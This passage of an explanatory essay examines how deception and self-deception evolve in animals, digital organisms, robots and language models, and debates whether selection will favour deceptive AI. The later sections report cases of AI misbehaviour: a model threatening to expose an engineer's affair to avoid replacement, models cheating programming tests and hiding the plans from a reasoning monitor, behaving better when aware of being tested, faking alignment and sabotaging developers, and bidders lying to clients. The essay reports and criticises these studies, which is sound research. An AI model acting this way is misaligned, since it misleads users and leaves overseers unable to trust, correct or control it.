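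Lamba and Nityananda's correlations therefore add little to the Munich experiments, which randomly varied participants' confidence. The human studies give reasonable evidence that expecting to persuade others makes people somewhat overconfident, and that overconfidence makes them more convincing. They cannot show that natural selection is responsible, because adults could have learned to be overconfident from years of seeing that confidence gets results, much as a drongo learns which false alarm to use.

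### Crayfish that fight as if they were strong

Male slender crayfish, *Cherax dispar*, raise their claws at rivals before fighting. Large claws look dangerous, but some contain little muscle. According to ASU Now's *Animals can also lie to themselves?* (2019), the strength of large-clawed males varies about tenfold. Males often settle disputes by comparing claws, so a male with large, weak claws can win without fighting. If he misjudges a stronger rival and loses a claw, the claw can take two years to grow back.

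Angilletta, Kubitz and Wilson (2019), in *Self-deception in nonhuman animals*, asked whether weak male crayfish behave as if they know they are weak. They used game theory to predict when a male should escalate a dispute. A male that knows his own strength should compare it with the strength he would expect from a rival with claws of that size, whereas a male that knows only his size should compare the two sets of claws. They measured the claws and strength of 97 males, then staged encounters between 20 of them and the other 77.

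The males escalated according to the relative size of their claws, even though size was a poor guide to strength. Those that were weak for their size escalated somewhat less often than the others, but far more often than expected if they had known their strength. The team concluded that these males were largely unaware of their own deception.

*Clawing your way to the top*, an earlier conference abstract by Angilletta and Wilson, reported a similar result. The crayfish seemed unaware of their relative strength. That strength hardly changed from one day to the next, so a weak male had plenty of time to find out that he was weak.

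A large, weak claw can deceive a rival whatever its owner knows. In Science News' *Size doesn't matter for crayfish's one-two crunch*, Wilson describes it as a way to bluff, and a newly moulted mantis shrimp bluffs in a similar way when it threatens an intruder. Calling the crayfish self-deceived is a further claim, and the experiment leaves at least three possibilities:

- **The male knows he is weak and bluffs anyway.** The results count against this, because such a male should avoid escalating. But he might escalate if he could run away before the first pinch, or if the benefits of winning were greater than the model assumed.
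- **The male has no idea how strong he is.** He uses the size of his claws because he has nothing better to go on, so he is wrong but not self-deceived.
- **The male has information about his strength but doesn't use it in disputes.** This would fit self-deception.

Angilletta argues for the third possibility. Crayfish use their claws to catch prey and drive off predators, so they have many chances to learn how hard they can pinch. They can also judge a rival's size and recognise previous opponents. He thinks selection could have given them the ability to judge strength too, if it improved their decisions.

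That argument is about what crayfish could know, and it doesn't rest on a measurement of what they do know. A male that can crush a snail learns that he is strong enough for snails, but not whether other males with claws like his are stronger. Weak males were slightly less aggressive, which suggests that some information about strength affects their decisions. It could also mean that they were in poorer condition and had less energy for fighting.

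The paper claims only that the crayfish meet "a condition required for self-deception". They do, but an animal that was merely ignorant would meet it too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the crayfish deceived themselves, though it is good evidence that an animal can deceive without knowing it.

### What would count as self-deception in an insect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* explains that the traditional philosophical account models self-deception on one person lying to another. The self-deceiver intentionally gets himself to believe something he knows is false. Many philosophers doubt that this describes people, and hardly anyone would attribute it to simpler animals such as beetles. A less demanding account drops the intention but still requires that the same individual have both a distorted representation and better information.

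An insect could meet that requirement in principle. For example, a researcher could first check that a male beetle with large, weak jaws fights as if they were strong, as the crayfish did. The researcher could then look for accurate information in behaviour unrelated to rivals. If the beetle consistently chose soft seeds that his jaws could crack over hard ones, something in his nervous system would be tracking his strength.

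Even then, the beetle might have two unconnected systems, one for feeding and one for fighting. Evidence of self-deception would have to show that information about his strength can reach the system that controls fighting but does not when a false display would help. For example, he might take his weakness into account against a rival that attacks without looking at his jaws, but ignore it against one that usually retreats from large jaws. Temporarily weakening some males' jaws would show whether this difference came from information about strength or from some other feature of weak males.

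Some animals seem to use information about themselves in fights. Elwood, in *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, reports contests in which larger losers persisted longer, while the winner's size made no difference. The losers apparently acted on their own size without judging their opponents. A large animal may simply take longer to tire, so persistence alone does not prove that it represents its own size. Still, researchers could use such contests to look for information that a self-deceiving animal would fail to use.

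### Why the concept does not apply to a plant

An *Ophrys* orchid produces a false signal, but only the bee that responds to it is misled. The orchid does not use any representation of itself as a female bee to decide what to do, so it has no picture of itself that the signal could distort or that better information could correct.

Plants respond to information about their surroundings and their own condition. A warm spell in winter can mislead a fruit tree into flowering as if spring had arrived, and frost may then kill the flowers. Even if a plant's response to temperature overrode a more reliable response to day length, calling this self-deception would stretch the term too far, because the term would then also apply to a heating system that followed the worse of its two thermostats.

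The concept of self-deception is useful only for organisms that have both a representation that guides several kinds of behaviour and can be wrong, and better information that could correct it. Humans clearly have both, and some other animals may. Nobody has given a good reason to think that plants, fungi or viruses do, however effectively they deceive or manipulate others.

### How many times self-deception evolved

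Biologists have counted dozens of origins of brood parasitism and social parasitism, but they have no comparable count for self-deception. They have reasonable evidence of it only in humans, and one crayfish species is a possible second case.

If the crayfish does deceive itself, self-deception probably evolved at least twice, because the last common ancestor of crayfish and humans lived over half a billion years ago and is unlikely to have had weapons to bluff with. But the two cases would share little beyond a false display and a deceiver that acts on it. Few researchers have built on the crayfish result so far, and the university repository that holds the paper lists only three works that cite it.

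Johnson and Fowler think their model applies to any species. If they are right, useful overconfidence could be common among animals that compete for valuable resources. But finding such overconfidence would not show that self-deception evolved repeatedly, because an animal can overrate itself without having better information to ignore. The repeated evolution of deception does not show this either, since most of the organisms that deceive have no beliefs about themselves.

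## Experiments with artificial agents: digital organisms, robots and language models

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray put a single self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into a simulated computer called Tierra. Tierra sometimes made copying errors, and it deleted old programs when its memory filled up, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and reproduced by running a neighbour's. Because they were shorter, they reproduced faster than their neighbours as long as there were enough neighbours to use.

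Ray called these programs parasites. Other programs then evolved resistance to them, and some became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. The original parasites did not manipulate their neighbours in the narrow sense, because they did not change the neighbours' behaviour, but the hyper-parasites did manipulate the parasites. This came close to aggressive mimicry, because parasites located the hyper-parasites' code by the same pattern of instructions that marks ordinary copying code.

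Ray wrote neither strategy into Tierra. Anyone who runs Tierra knows what the ancestor was and can restart evolution from it, whereas a biologist has to infer from a family tree that an orchid's ancestors did not deceive.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria accidentally came across a clearer case of deception, described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020). He wanted digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like Ray's, to evolve without replicating any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms' replication rates rose anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they appeared slow in the test despite replicating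 quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then randomized the test inputs to match those in the main environment. Organisms evolved that performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and surviving, after which it could replicate faster than its parent. Ofria finally stopped the trend by tracking replication rates in the main population and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

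These organisms fit the definition of functional deception. Their slowness in the test evolved because it led the testing program to keep them, as if they were slow in general. Selection among variants was the only cause, since the organisms neither learned from rewards nor had human text to imitate. Like the weeder in the rice field, Ofria removed only what his method could recognise. This is an anecdote from one project, so it shows that selection can produce such organisms but not how often it does.

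### Robots that compete for food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied false signals more systematically in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Groups of ten small wheeled robots searched an arena that contained food and poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Each robot's genome set the connections of a simple neural network, which turned sensor readings into movements and light. The researchers simulated 500 generations, copying the genomes of successful foragers with occasional mutations.

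The robots in each group were either genetically alike or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individuals or the best groups. When the robots were alike or selection acted on groups, their lights came to help others find food. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food. Other robots still tended to approach blue light, so the signal drew them away from the food. These groups did worse than groups that had no lights.

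*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009), a follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, examined why robots began approaching light. Early generations switched their lights on and off at random. But because successful robots gathered at the food, the arena was brightest there, and approaching blue light helped others find food. Robots then benefited from staying dark near food, and they evolved to give away less information about its location.

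The robots never completely stopped giving information away. As the lights became less informative, rivals responded to them less, so a robot gained less by staying dark. Selection against lighting up weakened until it only balanced new mutations, and the population kept a wide variety of signalling habits. A dark robot sends no false signal, so this counts as deception only under the definition used by d'Isa and colleagues, which includes withholding information. The 2007 result counts as deception whether or not withholding is included. Both results came from selection among variants, and they agree with the theory that related senders have more reason to be honest.

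### When imitation or competition leads to cooperation

Copying someone else's signal can also help agents to cooperate. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, start from the problem that a signal is useless until somebody responds to it, and a response is useless until signals carry information. Suppose a speaker knows which of *n* situations holds. It can either signal or do other work worth *u* to the team, and the team gains 1 if the listener guesses the situation correctly. A team that never communicates can average

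α = *u* + 1/*n*

A team that signals does better only if the listener guesses correctly more often than α. With four situations and *u* = 0.5, α is 0.75, but a listener that guesses blindly is right only 25 per cent of the time. A slightly informative signal therefore won't spread, and the team remains stuck without communication.

A speaker and listener that do not yet communicate can evolve to do so if their surroundings already contain useful signals. The listener evolves to respond to those signals, and the speaker then only has to imitate them. In Cope and McBurney's calculation, this takes one large mutation in the speaker, whereas without a responsive listener, both need matching mutations at the same time. If a large mutation has a probability of 1 per cent and the listener has four possible actions, the matching mutations are at least 400 times less likely than the single one.

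Cope and McBurney tested this with two simulated agents that earned a reward only when both stood on the same resource. Resources sometimes gave off a signal, and in some runs the agents could imitate it. When the agents evolved, the ability to imitate helped, but the evidence is weak because only three of ten runs succeeded with it and three of ten without it. Cope and McBurney also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it repeats actions that led to reward, and all of those runs succeeded. Agents that could imitate one of the resources' five signals averaged a reward of 11.9, compared with 9.8 for agents that could imitate none and 8.5 for agents that could imitate all five. Imitation became more common as performance rose and less common once performance levelled off, probably because an agent eventually does better if it can tell its partner from a resource.

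The copying here resembles a *Photuris* firefly's mimicry, but the two agents share every reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other. Imitating a signal leads to deception only when interests conflict.

Agents can also evolve restraint when their interests do conflict. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated environment with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. The programs met in pairs and could overwrite each other, and self-copying programs evolved. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one for every instruction it ran. One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost.

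An efficient program needs 11 units of energy to copy itself, so two programs that copy themselves without stealing each gain 13. If one steals 8 units from the other, the thief gains 19.4 and its victim 5. If both steal, each gains 11.4. A program therefore does better in any single encounter by stealing, yet stealing stayed rare across many populations, even when programs met at random and could not remember earlier encounters. Thieves drained the energy that both partners needed, which slowed them down and often stopped them from copying themselves. Programs that had saved energy ran faster and could overwrite a thief before it finished.

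Stealing did not disappear, however. In a version where stealing could evolve more easily, thieves made up between 8 and 31 per cent of the population on average, depending on how much they took at a time. In a simplified model, thieves took over if reproduction depended on how much energy a program had after an encounter, and cooperators took over if it depended on how much the program had before. When some programs received much more energy than others, populations that mixed at random collapsed into simpler programs with less energy, but populations in which programs met only their neighbours did not.

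The experiment by Jha and colleagues is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always favours exploitation, although even the cooperative programs reproduced by overwriting their partners. It is only indirect evidence about deception, because the researchers measured theft and the programs sent no false signals.

### A model in which fitness is capability plus deception

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers selection among AI systems that design their own successors. Program *m* produces program *n* as its successor with probability *Q*(*n*, *m*), and people give *m*'s successors computing resources in proportion to its fitness *f*(*m*). If *y*(*m*) is the amount of program *m* in one generation, the amount of program *n* in the next is the sum, over every possible parent *m*, of

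*Q*(*n*, *m*) × *f*(*m*) × *y*(*m*)

Biological mutations are mostly small and reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier program.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in such a tree. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness falls in each generation and selection can't prevent this. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached, and the fittest of them gradually outnumber all other programs.

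He then supposes that people who judge AI systems can be misled, so that a program's fitness is the sum of a part due to real capability, *c*, and a part due to its deception strategy, *d*:

*f*(*c*, *d*) = *f*_C(*c*) + *f*_D(*d*)

He also assumes that the two parts of fitness are inherited independently, so that a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor, and any degree of capability can go with any degree of deception. Total fitness is then highest only when both parts are. Since average fitness approaches this maximum, the population ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible.

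Suppose capability contributes up to 8 to a lineage's growth factor per generation, and deception up to 2. The most capable honest lineage then grows eightfold per generation, and an equally capable deceptive one grows tenfold. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs therefore rises by 25% each generation, reaching about 9 times its initial value after ten generations and 87 times after twenty.

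The result is sensitive to the assumption of independence. If the most deceptive strategy diverted resources from capability, reducing capability's contribution from 8 to 5, a deceptive lineage would total 7 and lose to the honest one. It would also lose if evaluators caught deceptive systems often enough to make *f*_D negative. The evaluators in the model never change their behaviour, whereas receivers in the game-theory models stop responding when too many signals are false. Harris acknowledges that he leaves out human responses and communication and strategy between AI systems. His proof shows where selection leads if deception increases fitness, but evidence that it does has to come from elsewhere.

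Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. He expects that systems would still exploit flaws in the tests, but that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular. Ofria's experience suggests that this protection might be limited, because his organisms evolved to produce misleading results on an automatic test that measured only speed.

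### Selected, reinforced and imitated deception

The programs behind chatbots, called language models, acquire most of their behaviour in other ways. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it by people. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. *AI Deception* traces deceptive tendencies to both stages, so a deceptive output can have at least three causes:

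- **Imitation.** The text that a model learns from includes propaganda, manipulative advertising and flattery, and the model can reproduce them without anyone rewarding it.
- **Reinforcement.** The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. If a false answer convinces the person or program that assigns the score, training makes such answers more common.
- **Selection among variants.** People keep, copy or buy some versions of a model and abandon others. If they prefer versions that mislead them, those versions spread.

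Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that whatever succeeds becomes more common. But it changes a single model during training, much as trial and error changes a drongo's calls, and does not need a population of competing models. Language models also learn by imitating human text, which includes lies, and this has no close counterpart in orchids or fireflies.

A false statement may also be an error. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or nonsensical content without gaining anything from it. A capuchin's deceptive alarm call differs from a mistaken one in a similar way.

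### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that competition between language-model agents produces deception as "an evolutionarily stable strategy". In its Bidding Arena experiment, two agents compete for a client's business in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent has a private profile with its true abilities, prices and timetable. In one scenario, neither agent can honestly promise what the client wants, which is an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One agent is a junior developer who would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

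The bidders were six language models from 2025. One version of their instructions told them only to emphasise their strengths, and the other added that they could misrepresent themselves if it helped them win. GPT-4o played both the client, which chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone, and the auditor, which compared those statements with the private profiles and counted the falsehoods. Two people who checked 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96 per cent of the time and usually agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

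Ying and colleagues use "evolution" to mean that an agent revises its own instructions once. The agent first takes part in a five-round session, learns how it did, and writes an analysis of why it won or lost, which it uses to make the revision. The table shows results before and after the revision, in that order, for agents whose original instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Contests won | Contests with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
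|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

After the revision, all six models won more contests and made false claims in more of their turns. But they had already made false claims in at least 84 per cent of contests before any feedback, so the feedback did not create the deception. The models' false claims probably came partly from imitating people, who exaggerate in sales pitches, and partly from instructions to win a contest that no honest bidder could fully deserve to win.

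The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The "before" figures match those for contests in which each bidder made a single statement. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100 per cent, as they do in the longer contests. Yet no model won more than 12 per cent of the single-statement contests in the first position or 8 per cent in the second. With one statement per contest, the last two columns should also be identical, but Qwen's "before" figures are 88 and 52 per cent. *Evolving Deception* explains neither discrepancy. A bidder in an evenly matched contest should win half the time, but every model in the table won less than half even after its revision.

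Ying and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of revision is more informative about whether deception is what makes agents win. They told some agents to prioritise honesty when revising their instructions, told others that deception was welcome, and let the rest decide for themselves. They tested Gemini, Qwen and Kimi in ten scenarios, and all the agents had permission to deceive. Kimi won 90 per cent of its contests when told that deception was welcome, but Gemini won all of its contests when told to prioritise honesty, so advice to be honest did not stop an agent from winning.

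Advice to be honest did not make the agents honest. Gemini and Kimi agents given this advice made false claims in only about 40 per cent of turns, but they averaged more than five separate false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without it. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the measure as a count of false claims, so the experiment has no group of honest bidders to compare with the deceptive ones.

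Instructions revised in one scenario were also tested in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 per cent of the contests, deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, and honesty-guided Qwen won 67 per cent. A promise to meet every requirement probably works with any client that can't check it, whereas an honest pitch has to fit the job. However, the gap between Qwen's two results is only three of the nine scenarios.

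The Bidding Arena experiment is evidence that language models readily misrepresent themselves when they compete for an uninformed client, and that one round of feedback doesn't discourage them. It doesn't show that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative could displace it. Testing that would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest ones, a rule by which winners leave more copies, and enough generations to see whether the honest ones spread. The experiment has no population and no generations. It also leaves out much of what keeps signals honest elsewhere, because the client never discovers that a bidder lied and never meets it again.

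### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou changed the models themselves instead of their instructions. Language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and another model played the audience and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the writing models on this feedback, for example by having a model learn from the winning versions.

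In their headline results, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to each model's starting level, so a large percentage can describe a small absolute change. If 2 per cent of posts had contained disinformation at first, a 188.6 per cent increase would bring the share to 5.8 per cent.

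El and Zou rewarded messages only for succeeding with the audience, not for being false. Training on the winning messages is a form of reinforcement. Picking the winners resembles selection, but the messages come from one model, and no variant of the model leaves more descendants than another. Imitation also contributed, since the models already produced some false messages, which training could make more common. Because the audience was simulated, the experiment can't show that people would reward the same falsehoods. A real customer might also return a product that did not match its description, which this audience could not do.

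### Reasoning that justifies rewarded behaviour

Many recent language models write out reasoning before they answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give models certain habits in simple settings, then gave them instructions that ruled those habits out. The models often kept the habits anyway. Their written reasoning contained plausible excuses for ignoring the instructions and played down the possible harm. Most of the leading models could spot this when asked to judge the reasoning. Smaller models missed some of it, and in rare cases accepted the excuses.

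This is the closest that any artificial system has come to self-deception. The model has accurate information, because the instructions are in front of it, but it gives a distorted account of what they require. As in Trivers's hypothesis, the account sometimes convinces an observer. But the training rewarded the behaviour whether or not the excuse convinced anybody, so persuasion does not explain why the excuses appeared. The models may have learned this style of excuse from human writing and applied it to whatever they were going to do anyway.

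It is also unclear whether the written reasoning guides the model's behaviour. If it doesn't, the reasoning is misleading, but the model isn't acting on a distorted understanding of its instructions. Researchers could test this by replacing the excuse with an accurate reading of the instructions and letting the model continue. If the model then obeyed, the distorted reasoning would have helped cause the disobedience.

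Ying and colleagues also report self-deception, which they measured by asking bidders whether their own statements had been deceptive. Under neutral or honesty-guided revision, the agents identified every deceptive statement the auditor had found. Under deception-guided revision, Gemini identified 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent, though neither ever called an honest statement deceptive. These agents still had their true profiles, so they had the better information, but their instructions had just encouraged them to win at all costs, and an agent that follows such instructions may also give a false report about itself. A missed falsehood could equally reflect a narrower idea of what counts as deceptive. In one of the study's examples, an agent admitted giving misleading information but called it "bluffing", which excuses a falsehood the agent had already acknowledged.

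### What developers have reported

Companies that build language models have described deceptive behaviour in their own systems. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to pass programming tests without solving the problems. Its written reasoning often included explicit plans to do this. Penalising these plans as well eventually removed them from the reasoning, but the model continued to cheat at a significant rate. Reinforcement learning therefore produced both the cheating and its concealment in a single model.

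OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported in 2025 that they had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert actions across a set of tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. References to possibly being in a test also became more common in the trained models' reasoning, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests. Unlike Ofria's organisms, the models could learn from plenty of text about AI testing, so they did not need a long history of selection to respond to signs of a test.

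Anthropic, another developer, found that imitation and reinforcement can combine. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims and to sabotage some of their work, although nobody had rewarded either behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the other behaviours. A likely explanation is that human text associates forbidden cheating with dishonesty in general, so reinforcing the cheating also brought out the dishonesty.

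Some of the best-known reports concern manipulation more than deception. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The affair was real within the scenario. Stories about machines that resist being switched off are common, and the model could plausibly have been imitating them, but the test does not rule out other causes.

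A model that exceeds its authority is deceptive only if it also hides or misreports what it did. To find the cause of any of these behaviours, researchers would need to know how often the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning, what the training rewarded, and which versions of the model the company discarded.

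## Whether the biological record predicts deception in advanced AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI systems are coming under natural selection much as organisms did. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates what selection produces with the cuckoo and with the fluke that makes ants climb grass. He argues that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Applied to deception, the argument runs as follows:

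1. AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and behaviour.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods.
3. People copy, buy and imitate some systems more than others.
4. Any population with these features undergoes natural selection.
5. Among living things, natural selection has produced deception many times.
6. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that might stop deceptive systems from spreading.
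7. Selection may therefore produce deceptive AI systems, even if nobody sets out to build them.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: variation, resemblance across generations and unequal copying. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer and its maker, Microsoft, adopted the technology behind Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions at least as clearly as browsers do.

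The counts of deceptive flowers and ant mimics support premise 5, but they are much better evidence that deception may arise than that it will, since only about 1% of bird species are obligate brood parasites.

To support premise 6, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the company with the second agent may do better and others may copy it. He also expects some traits to evolve repeatedly in AI, as eyes and camouflage did in animals, and one of these is merely appearing useful. People reward answers they believe are right, so a system that tells them what they expect to hear can do well even when it is wrong.

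### What Lewontin's conditions leave open

Hendrycks supports the step from these conditions to natural selection with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring have the same trait as their parents, the change is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer.

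Suppose 20 per cent of AI systems are deceptive (*z* = 1) and the rest are honest (*z* = 0). If each deceptive system leaves three copies and each honest one leaves two, the covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.16, and the average number of copies is 2.2. The deceptive share rises by 0.16/2.2, or 7 percentage points, to 27 per cent. If each deceptive system instead leaves one copy, the covariance is −0.16, the average is 1.8, and the share falls to 11 per cent.

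Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on deception. The conditions don't determine whether selection favors it. That depends on whether deceptive systems get copied more than others, and Harris's mathematical model also has to make an assumption about this.

### The domestication objection

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild.

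Boudry and Friederich rely on an account by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring are accurate but imperfect copies of their parents, individuals mostly differ in small ways, and an individual's success depends on its own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating. AI is also far from the most Darwinian cases, since developers redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from rivals. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the fact that people choose which systems to keep and have some idea of what they want.

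Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His premises use a broad sense that includes breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks says the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal to which traits result, though not to whether selection occurs.

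Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They class AI as domesticated because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. This doesn't make AI safe, because an army could select AI weapons for lethality, just as people bred some dogs to fight. A domesticated population's traits depend on what its breeders want, and Boudry and Friederich expect most breeders of AI to want docile systems.

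They do not think competition between companies will necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But the comparison is less reassuring about deception than about accidents, because plane crashes are widely reported, while customers deceived by an AI system do not know there is anything to avoid.

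Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfish aims. They object that this explanation is nearly circular, because it assumes the system is already selfish. The objection works against deception that begins with a plan, but functional deception can begin with variants that happen to mislead whoever selects them. Orchids have no aims to hide, and neither did Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to look slow only in his test.

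Their other reply is harder to answer. They say that, to evolve in this way, deception would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing it and selecting effectively against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

### Breeders, ecosystems and very simple replicators

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), makes a version of the evolutionary argument that allows for human control. It discusses systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI variants survive or disappear in an open environment. It claims that in the ecosystem scenario even very simple replicators "reliably" evolve cheating, parasitism,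 deception and manipulation.

Ray's Tierra supports part of this claim, since its programs soon evolved parasitism and the parasites' victims evolved ways to exploit the parasites. But "reliably" is too strong, because theft usually stayed rare in the populations of self-copying programs that could steal energy from one another. The clearest digital case of deception came from a breeder scenario, since Ofria's own software selected which mutants to delete. So deception can evolve while people still control copying.

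The claim that simple systems can manipulate others is better founded. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The virus shows that this is possible in principle, but its abilities come from a long history of selection in animals, which no AI system has had.

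The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the way AI developers share their work. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this sharing to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of through their own mutations. The comparison is a good reason to doubt Boudry and Friederich. Gene sharing makes bacterial ancestry harder to trace, but selection for resistance continues and resistance spreads faster.

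### The exchange of 2026

Müller and colleagues also criticised the domestication argument. Boudry quotes their criticisms at length and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*; *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) is a version of the same essay. He also wrote a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Both sides agree that AI systems evolving without human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close this is and how much protection human control offers until then.

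One dispute is whether selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. When a company publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". The company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that dog breeds and crop varieties also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders who wanted different things, and that someone who selects a model for a harmful purpose is still a breeder.

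Boudry is right that having many selectors is not the same as having none. But those selectors can still push in the same direction, because almost every buyer wants a system that seems competent. If seeming competent is easier than being competent, thousands of independent buyers will all favour the same kind of deception without wanting it, in addition to any swindlers who favour deception on purpose.

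They also disagree about selection for intelligence. According to Müller and colleagues, breeders mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control, such as fur colour or milk, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability and so reduce the cognitive advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

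Unlike a chess program, whose skill is confined to the board, a language model can predict what people will find convincing. Greater skill at this makes deception easier, even if it doesn't give the model a motive to deceive. But a more capable model also has less reason to fake a solution, because it can solve more problems honestly, and it gives developers a better tool for checking other systems. The argument from intelligence therefore identifies a danger but doesn't show that it will outweigh these benefits.

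The two sides are closer on resistance to control. Müller and colleagues point out that antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and they expect any imperfect control of evolving AI to select for the ability to escape it. Boudry accepts this for feral AI. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But most parasites would die without their hosts. An AI system might instead compete with people for electricity and computers, in which case this restraint would not apply.

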